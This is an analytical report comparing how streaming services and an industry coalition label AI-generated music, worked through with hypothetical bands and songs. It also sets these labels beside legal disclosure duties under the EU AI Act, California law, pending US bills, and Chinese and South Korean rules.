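The AI Persona badge limits recommendations of an artist's music far more than an AI credit does. By default, Spotify leaves AI Personas out of all its editorial and algorithmic recommendations. It recommends their music only to listeners who have shown interest, such as by following one of them. Spotify has promised not to down-rank a track because its makers disclosed using AI.

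Spotify says it focuses on identity because artists use AI in many different ways, whereas it can determine fairly clearly whether a profile represents a real person. This argument has some merit, because a reviewer can look for concerts, interviews and old photographs and doesn't have to decide whether a saxophone part is "key". Listeners had also told Spotify that they dislike discovering that a seemingly human artist is an AI persona.

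The results can still be odd. Someone who generates a thousand songs in Suno and releases them under an abstract logo doesn't get the badge, because there is no photorealistic identity. A songwriter who sings and plays everything herself, but uses an AI-generated portrait of an invented woman, meets Spotify's description and would lose her recommendations. Telisha Jones would probably lose hers too if Spotify judged Xania Monet's avatar to be photorealistic, even though Jones has appeared on television to explain how she makes the songs.

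Spotify also gives AI Personas little reason to declare themselves. An artist who declares loses recommendations, while one who doesn't loses them only if Spotify reviews the profile. If Spotify then applies the "Likely" badge, the artist can confirm it, and Spotify replaces it with the ordinary one. According to iMusician's *Tidal Bans All Fully AI-Generated Music, Aims to Delete 27M Tracks*, the text behind the ordinary badge reads "This artist has shared with Spotify that their public identity is AI-generated." Listeners would therefore see the same words whether the artist declared voluntarily or only confirmed Spotify's badge. Spotify could easily keep a lasting record of which artists declared before it labelled them, which would give artists some reason to declare early.

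Spotify's treatment of AI music goes well beyond the badges. Houghton reported on 20 October that Spotify had removed 50 million "AI slop" tracks from its recommendations, about a fifth of its catalogue if the catalogue is near the 253 million tracks that Luminate counted across streaming services. The badges probably account for only a small part of the 50 million, because Spotify began its reviews with artists who already had an audience. Spotify also says it tries to keep spam and low-effort music out of recommendations "based on available signals". Most of the affected tracks may therefore carry no mark visible to listeners or uploaders.

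### YouTube Music

YouTube Music is the only one of the three that labels individual tracks without relying on what the supplier declares. On 14 October it began putting an "AI" badge below the song's name on the Now Playing screen. Li (2026), in *YouTube Music rolling out AI labels in the Now Playing screen*, reports that the badge is for music "created primarily using generative AI", and that YouTube's example is a track whose maker used a generative model "to create the composition and vocals". YouTube finds these tracks using its own detection tools and information from its music partners.

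This is the closest any service has come to the coalition's proposal. The badge uses the same two capital letters as the coalition's black tile, and "primarily" resembles the coalition's "primary portion". But YouTube has nothing like the AI-Assisted label. McNeal (2026) points out in *Hate AI songs?* that music with minimal AI use could go unlabelled, so our singer would probably not get a badge for her strings.

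Tapping the badge opens a short explanation, but reports differ on how specific it is. *YouTube Is Tackling A Big Problem With Music Transparency* (Bonnett, 2026) describes it as showing whether AI partly altered the track or generated it in full. But McNeal quotes an example that covers both possibilities in one sentence: "This audio was altered or fully generated using AI." If YouTube uses that sentence for every labelled track, listeners can't tell which one applies. The word "altered" is also puzzling, because a human performance that AI merely altered was not created primarily with generative AI and shouldn't have the badge.

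The badge will reach many more people once YouTube extends it to its main app, where most of the listening happens. ROMBO Magazine found no date for this. The main app already has a separate AI label for videos, which YouTube made more prominent in May. YouTube still requires creators to disclose AI use, and if they don't, it applies the label itself when its systems detect significant photorealistic AI, according to Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube will now automatically detect and label AI videos*. Photorealistic AI music videos get the prominent label, but animated ones don't. A human recording could therefore have an AI label in the main app because of its video, while a Suno song with an animated video would depend on the new music badge to show that it is AI-generated. YouTube will need to make clear which label refers to the video and which refers to the music.

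So far the label has no other effect on a track. Bonnett calls the badge "informational only" and thinks YouTube should follow TIDAL, which said it would tag AI music and stop paying royalties on it. ROMBO Magazine, citing TechCrunch, reports that YouTube is working on a filter that would let listeners remove AI music. A filter would make a mistaken badge considerably more harmful. A musician with a wrong badge now suffers some embarrassment and perhaps a few skipped plays, but a filter would hide her music from everyone who had switched it on.

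### Amazon Music

Amazon Music seems to have no AI label of its own. NerdWallet's *Is Your Favorite New Artist Actually an AI Robot?* reported in late 2025 that the service didn't label AI content. Dynamoi's *Is AI Music Allowed on Amazon Music?* (2026) found in March that Amazon had no public policy on AI music and didn't require suppliers to disclose it. Dynamoi sells music promotion and is not an ideal source, but Ingham also saw no label on Amazon for the AI act Sunlashed in June. Nothing more recent suggests a change. Amazon could have adopted a policy since then without attracting much notice, though a visible label would probably have made the news.

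The large distributors all deliver music to Amazon, so Amazon could ask them for the AI information they have begun sending to Spotify. It would also be the easiest big service for the coalition to persuade, because it has no competing label to replace.

### The systems compared

The table sets the services' systems beside the coalition's labels.

| Label | What triggers it | Who decides | Where it shows | What follows |
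|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition's AI-Generated | AI made all or the primary portion of the recording's creative elements | Supplier | Beside the track, if a service adopts it | Nothing on the services; exclusion from ARIA's charts |
| Coalition's AI-Assisted | AI made some expressive elements of a substantially human recording | Supplier | Beside the track, if a service adopts it | Nothing |
| Apple Music's Made With AI | AI made a material portion of the recording, composition, artwork or video | Supplier, who must declare it | On tagged content, once Apple launches it | Nothing announced |
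| Spotify's AI Credits | AI performed a whole role, such as vocalist | Supplier, who may declare it | Song credits in the mobile app | No down-ranking for disclosure |
| Spotify's AI Persona | The artist's public identity is an AI-generated, photorealistic human | Artist or Spotify | Artist profile and search; playlists to follow | No recommendations by default |
| YouTube Music's AI badge | Generative AI primarily created the track | YouTube, using partners' information and its own detection | Now Playing screen | Nothing yet; a filter is in development |
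| Amazon Music | No label found | | | |

Only the coalition's labels distinguish mostly human recordings from mostly AI-made ones. That is the best argument for them over the services' own labels, since a listener who avoids AI singers may not mind AI strings. Spotify's credits are often detailed enough to make this distinction, but listeners have to find the credits and work it out themselves.

### A human band with an AI singer

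A rock band writes its own song and plays every instrument, but uses AI to generate the lead vocal. The four members appear in real photographs on their profile and album cover. The band answers its distributor's questions truthfully, and the distributor can send AI data to every service.

Under the coalition's rules, the AI lead vocal is enough to give the band the black tile.

Apple's label should apply as well. The lead vocal is surely a material portion of a rock song, so the distributor has to use the Track tag but not the Composition tag. Listeners will see "Made With AI" once Apple launches the label.

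On Spotify, the distributor can credit AI as the vocalist. Listeners on a phone see this only if they open the song's credits, but it is more informative than either of the other two labels because it identifies the part that AI performed. The band is not an AI Persona because its members are real, and Spotify can keep recommending the song.

YouTube's rules are the hardest to apply to this track. Because the band wrote the song, it doesn't match YouTube's example of a model that creates both the composition and the vocals. YouTube hasn't explained whether it decides that AI "primarily" created a track by counting the AI-made parts or by weighing their importance. The band's honest answer to its distributor might help YouTube find the track but wouldn't settle how to classify it. Amazon shows no label. Deezer's and TIDAL's rules target wholly AI-made tracks, which TIDAL has announced it will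 ban, so they shouldn't apply to this one.

Now suppose the band re-records the vocal with a human singer, but the members are private people and replace their photographs with AI-generated pictures of four musicians who don't exist. They also use these pictures on the album cover. The next table compares the two versions, again assuming that everyone follows the declaration rules.

| System | AI lead vocal, real photographs | Human lead vocal, AI-made photographs |
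|---|---|---|
| Coalition's labels | AI-Generated | None |
| Apple Music | Made With AI | Made With AI, for the cover |
| Spotify's AI Credits | AI vocalist | None |
| Spotify's AI Persona | None | Badge, and no recommendations by default |
| YouTube Music | Unclear | None |
| Amazon Music | None | None |

The entirely human recording fares worse on Spotify than the one with the synthetic singer. Apple's label appears on both, for unrelated reasons. A listener who uses both services could easily think they disagree about how the band made its record, but they use different criteria.

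If the band used the AI vocal without disclosing it, the first version could lose all its AI labels. Spotify would have no credit to show, and the untagged recording would be treated as human on Apple's service unless Apple checked it. YouTube might still detect the AI vocal, but a standard detector can easily miss a song in which only the vocals are synthetic.

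## How the labels compare with legal duties to disclose AI

The coalition's scheme has no penalty for a band that hides the fact that its singer is AI, though doing so may now be illegal in some countries. Several new laws also apply to the companies that make music generators, none of which signed up to the labels.

The record industry has labelled music voluntarily before, and on that occasion it was trying to keep legislators away.

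### The explicit-lyrics label

In 1985 Tipper Gore, whose husband Al was a senator, and several other well-connected women in Washington founded the Parents Music Resource Center. They wanted record companies to rate albums for sex, violence, drugs and the occult, roughly as Hollywood rates films. The Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing that September, where Frank Zappa, John Denver and Dee Snider of Twisted Sister spoke against the idea. The committee was not considering a bill, but everyone understood that one could follow.

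On 1 November the RIAA agreed with the campaigners that its members would either put a warning on explicit albums or print the lyrics on the sleeve. Record companies were asking Congress for a levy on blank cassettes at the time, and Zappa told the committee that this was why they were giving way.

Each record company decided which of its albums needed a warning, and no outside board reviewed those decisions. By 1990 about twenty states were considering bills to make warnings compulsory. The RIAA then introduced the uniform black-and-white Parental Advisory label, and many sponsors dropped their bills. Louisiana's legislature passed one anyway, but the governor vetoed it.

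So the label helped keep legislators out, but it did much less to keep explicit records away from children, at least at first. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission reported that record companies were marketing labelled albums to teenagers, and that shops sold them to the unaccompanied 13- to 16-year-olds it sent to buy them 85% of the time. By 2013 that rate had fallen to 47%. These figures measure how shops behaved, not whether the right albums had labels or whether parents found them useful. Walmart, however, refused to stock labelled albums, which gave record companies a reason to make edited versions, and also a reason to leave the label off.

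The biggest difference from the AI labels is how easily anyone could check a record company's decision in 1985. A parent who played an unlabelled album and heard swearing knew the company had got it wrong. Most people can't reliably hear whether a voice is synthetic, so a false AI declaration can go unnoticed for years.

In 1985 the RIAA's members sold most of the records in American shops, so a promise from them covered most of the market. The majors now deliver less than 4% of new tracks. The record industry was also reluctant in 1985 and had to be pressed by campaigners, whereas in 2026 it is pressing reluctant streaming services.

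### What the AI Act requires of a music generator

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Article 50 of its AI Act, which Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces as amended in July 2026, imposes two duties that matter for music. Companies that provide generative AI must mark its output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. People who use AI professionally to make a deepfake must tell the audience.

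Suppose that in October 2026 a man types one sentence into Suno and gets a country ballad, sung by a male voice that isn't any real person's. He releases it worldwide through a distributor, as he has done with dozens of other songs that earn him a little money every month. His profile shows a plain logo. The coalition would want this song to carry the black tile.

Suno must mark the songs it generates under EU rules. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give a song as an example of synthetic content, and the marking duty applies whether or not the song resembles anyone. The maker of a generator must also mark material that people later mix with their own, such as strings that a singer adds to her chorus. The duty covers American companies that offer their software in the EU. Tools that only assist with standard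 editing are exempt. This probably exempts most AI mastering, which the coalition's labels also leave out.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed part of Article 50. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to start marking their output, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Suno released v6 on 9 September. If v6 counts as a new system rather than an update, Suno had no extra time to start marking its output. The regulation did not postpone the deepfake duty.

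A company can show that it complies by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drew up. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission says about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. Those that don't sign have to prove in some other way that their methods are good enough.

Under the code, signatories should use marks that survive recompression, pitch shifting and time stretching, as far as this is technically feasible. The same changes kept Deezer's experimental classifier from detecting AI tracks. By 2 February 2027, signatories must also have a system that lets third-party software find and read their watermarks. If it works, a streaming service could check a supplier's form against the file, at least for music from the companies that signed. Such checks would improve the accuracy of the coalition's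 labels more than anything in the coalition's announcement.

### Whether an invented singer is a deepfake

Under the EU AI Act, a songwriter who releases a ballad with an AI-generated voice must himself disclose the use of AI only if the ballad is a deepfake. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or AI-altered content that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear to be authentic or truthful. If the voice belongs to no real person, it does not resemble an existing person, so on a plain reading the songwriter does not have to disclose it.

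The European Commission reads the definition more broadly and considers it enough for the content to resemble someone who "can plausibly exist". It counts a voice or a performance as part of what makes a person, and it treats realistic AI personas as persons. It also takes authenticity to include whether real people took part in making the content. The ballad has a realistic voice, and many listeners would wrongly assume that a human sang it, so on this reading it is probably a deepfake.

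There is a reasonable case for the broad reading, since the Act is meant to reduce deception and a fake news clip can deceive people as effectively with an invented eyewitness as with a cloned politician. But under that reading, the word "existing" would exclude little beyond dragons and people who fly without machines, two of the Commission's own examples. And the Commission's only example of a musical deepfake is AI-generated music that resembles the style of existing artists. It doesn't discuss a song that imitates nobody. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

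Even on the broad reading, content is not a deepfake if its likely audience doesn't expect it to be authentic. Judging by Deezer's survey, most listeners still seem to assume the music they stream is human-made. An electronic instrumental would be less likely to count as a deepfake, because it has no voice that listeners could mistake for a real person's.

If the ballad is a deepfake, the man benefits from a lighter rule for evidently artistic works, which the European Commission says include music. He must still disclose the AI, but in a way that doesn't spoil the work. In its code, the Commission normally asks for a short spoken disclaimer at the start of an audio deepfake. For artistic works in an app, it accepts an icon next to the audio if people can see it without tapping anything. The coalition has a very similar label in mind, a tile beside the track title.

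The Act exempts people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional way, but a monthly royalty payment, however small, probably disqualifies him. The Commission regards any activity that brings regular economic benefit as professional. Living outside Europe wouldn't exempt him either, because he chose to release the song there.

### The artist has the duty, but the service has the screen

Streaming services have no duty under Article 50 if they only pass on music that others made. The European Commission "strongly" encourages them to preserve marks and labels. It expects those who do have the duty to make sure audiences see the label, for example through contracts with their distributors.

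Universal may be able to negotiate with Spotify about its app, but an artist on a distributor's standard contract can't. Where the service offers no visible label, the artist could perhaps put an "AI" icon on the cover image, if the service accepts it. With a widely adopted version of the coalition's scheme, the artist could tick a box on the distributor's form and the label would appear.

YouTube is a partial exception because the EU's Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on very large platforms. One measure these platforms can take to reduce risks to the public is to prominently mark realistic but false audio and video.

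The largest fine for breaking Article 50 of the EU AI Act is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small businesses. A musician who counts as a small business with a turnover of €40,000 could therefore be fined at most €1,200. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach, including a rival musician or a listener, can complain to the national authority. The coalition has announced no comparable penalties or complaints process for its labels.

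The rules don't apply to deepfakes made before 2 August 2026, so Xania Monet's 2025 songs and Randy Travis's "Where That Came From" need no label in Europe.

### California and the bills in Congress

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, applies mainly to companies that make AI generators with more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems generate, recording the company, the system and the time, and offer the public a free tool to read it. They must also let users add a disclosure that people can see or hear. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day of a violation counts separately. An amendment of October 2025 moved the starting date from 1 January to 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's.

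Suno has enough users to qualify, so the ballad should contain the hidden disclosure. But the man can decline to add a visible one, in which case his listeners won't see any disclosure.

From 1 January 2027, the amendment also requires large online platforms to look for such data and show people that it exists, and bars them from knowingly removing it. It defines these platforms as social media, file-sharing and mass-messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users. YouTube probably fits this definition, but Spotify and Apple Music probably don't, because they mostly deliver music to people who play no part in uploading it.

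A bill in Congress would go further. Senators Brian Schatz, John Curtis and Mark Warner announced the AI Labeling Act on 25 June 2026, fifteen days before the coalition announced its labels. According to the official record of the U.S. Senate's *AI Labeling Act of 2026* (2026), the bill was introduced on 24 June and went to the Commerce Committee, which also held the 1985 hearing on explicit lyrics. It doesn't appear to have advanced since. Unless both houses pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and the senators will have to reintroduce it, as they did with an earlier version.

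According to Music Business Worldwide's *US senators revive bill that would force AI-generated audio, video and images* (2026), the bill would require generator companies to attach both a visible and a machine-readable disclosure. This would close the gap in California's law, because the man couldn't opt out. Youbeat reports that platforms with at least 10 million monthly American users, or more than $1.5 billion in annual revenue, would have to flag the content and could not remove the disclosures. Spotify and Apple would easily meet either threshold, but whether a music service counts as a platform depends on the bill's definitions. If it does, the ballad would have a visible AI label on Spotify even if the man had declared nothing.

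The bill's supporters include SAG-AFTRA and three groups that represent songwriters and composers, among them the Songwriters Guild of America. Songwriters' own organisations are not in the coalition, so the bill gives them another way to push for disclosure. Senator Warner's office (2026) also published statements of support from the National Association of Voice Actors and the Authors Guild.

The *Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act* (Congress Docket, 2026), a House bill from April, would require a disclosure on audio or visual content that generative AI created or "substantially modified". That wording would plausibly cover a vocal like Randy Travis's, where a model changed who seemed to be singing. The bill would also set up task forces at the National Institute of Standards and Technology to work on ways of identifying AI-made content. According to its legislative record, it had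 gone no further than two House committees.

None of these measures is specific to music. American legislation written with singers in mind, such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 and the NO FAKES Act in Congress, mainly protects people against unauthorised copies of their voices. The man's ballad doesn't copy anyone's voice, so this legislation wouldn't affect it.

### China and South Korea

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, are the only ones here that clearly place a duty on the service that plays the song. Generator companies must add a hidden tag to the file's metadata and, in many cases, a noticeable label. For audio, this label can be a spoken notice, a visible notice in the app or a short rhythmic signal, which the accompanying national standard specifies as "AI" in Morse code. A user can ask for a file without the noticeable label, but then becomes responsible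 for labelling it, and the company must keep a record for at least six months.

Services that distribute content to the public must then check what they receive. If the ballad's file still has its hidden tag, the service has to tell listeners that the song is AI-generated. If the tag is missing but the man declares that he used AI, as the measures require him to, the service describes the song as possibly AI-generated. If he says nothing and the service finds other traces of AI, it describes the song as suspected to be AI-generated.

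So a Chinese service has to show how good the evidence is, and if the only evidence is the supplier's declaration, the label says "possibly". The coalition's scheme relies entirely on the supplier's declaration, and a listener can't tell a careful one from a careless one. But China's three labels don't show how much of the song AI made. They also depend on close state supervision of online platforms, which few people in the music industry would want. The measures set no fines and leave punishment to other laws.

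South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies that offer generative AI must tell users about it in advance and mark the output as AI-made. If sound or pictures are hard to distinguish from reality, the notice must be one that people can clearly recognise. The rule is less strict for artistic works, similar to the EU's. These duties apply to companies that provide AI products or services, not to someone who merely uses one to make a song. Suno would have to mark the ballad for the man who ordered it, but neither he nor the streaming service would have to tell listeners. Fines go up to 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any for at least the first year.

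The table follows the ballad through each set of rules.

| Rules | Who must act | What listeners of the ballad see | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition's labels | Nobody; the supplier may declare | Black tile, if the supplier declares and the service shows it | None |
| EU, marking | Generator company | Nothing, unless someone checks the file | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU, deepfakes | Professional user of the AI | An AI label, if an invented singer counts as a deepfake | The same |
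| California | Generator company; some platforms from 2027 | Nothing, unless the user chooses a visible disclosure | $5,000 per violation per day |
| AI Labeling Act (a bill) | Generator company and large platforms | An AI label, if music services count as platforms | Not in force |
| China | Generator company, user and service | A label that reflects the strength of the evidence | Depends on other laws |
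| South Korea | Company offering the AI | Probably nothing on a streaming service | 30 million won |

### Whether the labels help anyone comply

IFPI says the labels support compliance but doesn't name any law. The most common legal duty is to mark the file when the AI generates it, which only the company that runs the AI, such as Suno, can do. The labels don't help meet this duty because they appear in an app, not in the file.

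The claim is stronger where the law requires someone to tell the listener about the use of AI. The black tile would suit the EU's deepfake rule well, because it would be in plain view and its main visual element is a capitalised "AI", as the European Commission's code calls for. Spotify's AI Credits would probably not meet the rule, because the Commission says that information under layers of menus isn't clear enough.

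The white tile doesn't meet the code's design rules, because its "ai" is in lower case. This usually won't matter, since a few synthetic strings are unlikely to make a recording a deepfake. But if Warner made the Randy Travis record today, it would most likely be AI-Assisted. In Europe it would also very probably be a deepfake, since it reproduces a real man's voice in a performance he never gave, and the definition applies even though he consented. Warner would then need to disclose the AI, and the coalition's label for the record wouldn't comply with the code. Warner could still argue that the tile satisfies the Act itself, but it wouldn't have the code's protection.

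The code had been public for a month when the coalition unveiled its icons, though the coalition may have settled on the designs before the code came out. The code's annex reports that the EU tested possible icons on people in several countries, and that designs with a word such as "modified" were significantly clearer than those without. The EU therefore offers one icon that reads "AI generated" and another "AI modified". Chinese rules similarly call for a text label saying that the content is generated or synthetic, not just "AI". Adding "AI" and a descriptive word to each of the coalition's icons would bring them closer to both systems.

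The labels and the law also cover different things. New photographs of invented musicians, like those of the Velvet Sundown, could well be deepfakes under the Commission's reading, but the coalition's labels leave out cover art and video, so a record company that relied on the labels alone might miss a legal duty. Conversely, our singer gets a white tile for strings that the EU probably wouldn't require her to mention. The labels don't cover lyrics from a chatbot, and neither does Article 50, which requires a visible disclosure for AI-written text only when it informs the public on matters of public interest.

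The information behind the labels would help a company comply in many countries at once. A record company that has established who sang, what a generator added and where the cover came from can work out what each country requires, but it can't do so if it has recorded only "AI-Assisted". IFPI mentions that metadata will support the icons, and that metadata probably has more legal value than the icons themselves.

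The coalition could also give its scheme official standing through the EU's code, which lets industries write their own good practices for disclosing deepfakes if these are public and fully consistent with the code. The music guidelines could cover how artists should label a synthetic lead vocal and where apps should show the label. To be consistent with the code, the coalition would need to capitalise the lettering on the white tile.

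### Whether voluntary labels hold off a law

The Parental Advisory label suggests that voluntary labels can reduce pressure for a law. Legislators in 1990 wanted a warning on records, the industry supplied one, and most of the pressure went away. The RIAA may be trying the same thing again, given that it announced the AI labels about two weeks after the Senate bill appeared.

China's measures and South Korea's Act were already in force by July 2026, and the EU had passed the AI Act two years earlier, so the labels came too late to prevent any of them. For companies that sell music in those places, a shared set of definitions looks much more like preparation for complying with the rules than an attempt to prevent them.

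Even in the United States, the bill would mostly burden AI companies and large platforms, and the record companies have little reason to protect either from regulation. The explicit-lyrics bills would have regulated the record companies themselves, so they had a much stronger motive to act before legislators did. SAG-AFTRA supports both the labels and the bill, so at least one member of the coalition doesn't regard them as alternatives.

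The labels could still weaken the case for a law, even if nobody intends them to. A senator who doesn't want to vote for the bill can say that the industry is dealing with the problem. Streaming services, which would avoid a legal duty if the bill failed, could say the same. The argument would be weak while no service shows the labels, but it would get stronger with each service that did.

A better argument for having both is that they provide different information. A legal duty on AI music generators to mark their files is fairly easy to enforce, because a handful of companies make most AI music and the authorities know where to find them. The mark can show that AI made some of the sound in a track, but not whether that sound is the lead vocal or a faint string part. A law requiring artists to disclose this difference would be hard to enforce fairly and, in the United States, might also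 violate the constitutional protection against compelled speech. The coalition's labels are meant to make the distinction, but they rely entirely on people's honesty. The mark would catch many of those who lie about using AI at all, and the voluntary label could then tell listeners what the AI did.

Youbeat similarly calls the labels and the bill complementary. For now, American listeners have neither. The hidden marks that California requires don't appear on a streaming service's screen, and if the bill lapses in January, Spotify and Apple Music will decide for themselves whether to show a visible label.
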